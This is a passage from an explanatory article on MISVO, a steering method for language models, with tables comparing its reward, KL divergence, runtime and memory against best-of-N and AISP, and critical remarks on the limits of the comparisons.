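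| Code, Llama 3 | 1,024 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO had the highest average in six of the seven settings, including a tie with best-of-N on code with Llama 3. Its two leads over best-of-N on code correspond to about three or four problems out of 120. On preferences, it beat best-of-N with every model. For LFM2.5, the average reward of each new round also rose, so MISVO was improving the steered model and not just collecting more attempts.

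The same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so the preference gains may partly reflect responses that suit that model. The code results have a similar limitation, because MISVO and best-of-N both choose a program by running the tests that determine its score. A programmer could do this only if the tests already existed.

A separate test on 100 prompts measured how far steering moved LFM2.5 from its original predictions. The last column gives the KL divergence summed over all positions in text written by the unsteered model.

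| | Reward | Total KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| The same without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| With a squared-length penalty | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| With a direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | not measured |

The Fisher penalty reduced the divergence by about 70% compared with unpenalised steering, with no loss of reward. The squared-length result is weaker evidence about the choice of penalty, because the divergence was so small that steering had barely changed the model's output. Entesari and colleagues report only one strength for the squared-length penalty, and a weaker one might have reached a higher reward.

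MISVO is also "minimally invasive" only compared with other steering methods. Best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as before, so for N = 256 its KL divergence from the original model can't exceed ln 256, or about 5.5. MISVO's figure of 47.5 is more than eight times that limit, though the two are not strictly comparable because MISVO's covers only text written by the unsteered model.

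Equal numbers of responses also don't mean equal time or memory. Entesari and colleagues measured both on one Nvidia H200 graphics card, with 256 responses per prompt:

| | LFM2.5, time | LFM2.5, memory | Gemma 3, time | Gemma 3, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 24.4 s | 3.7 GB | 79.1 s | 12.2 GB |
| AISP | 43.3 s | 3.5 GB | 195.7 s | 10.5 GB |
| MISVO | 49.3 s | 10.7 GB | 167.1 s | 38.8 GB |

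MISVO outperformed best-of-N when both generated the same number of responses, but it took about twice as long and used about three times as much memory. In the time MISVO needs for 256 responses, best-of-N could generate more than 500. Entesari and colleagues don't report how best-of-N performs with that many, so their results don't show whether MISVO would still do better given the same amount of time.
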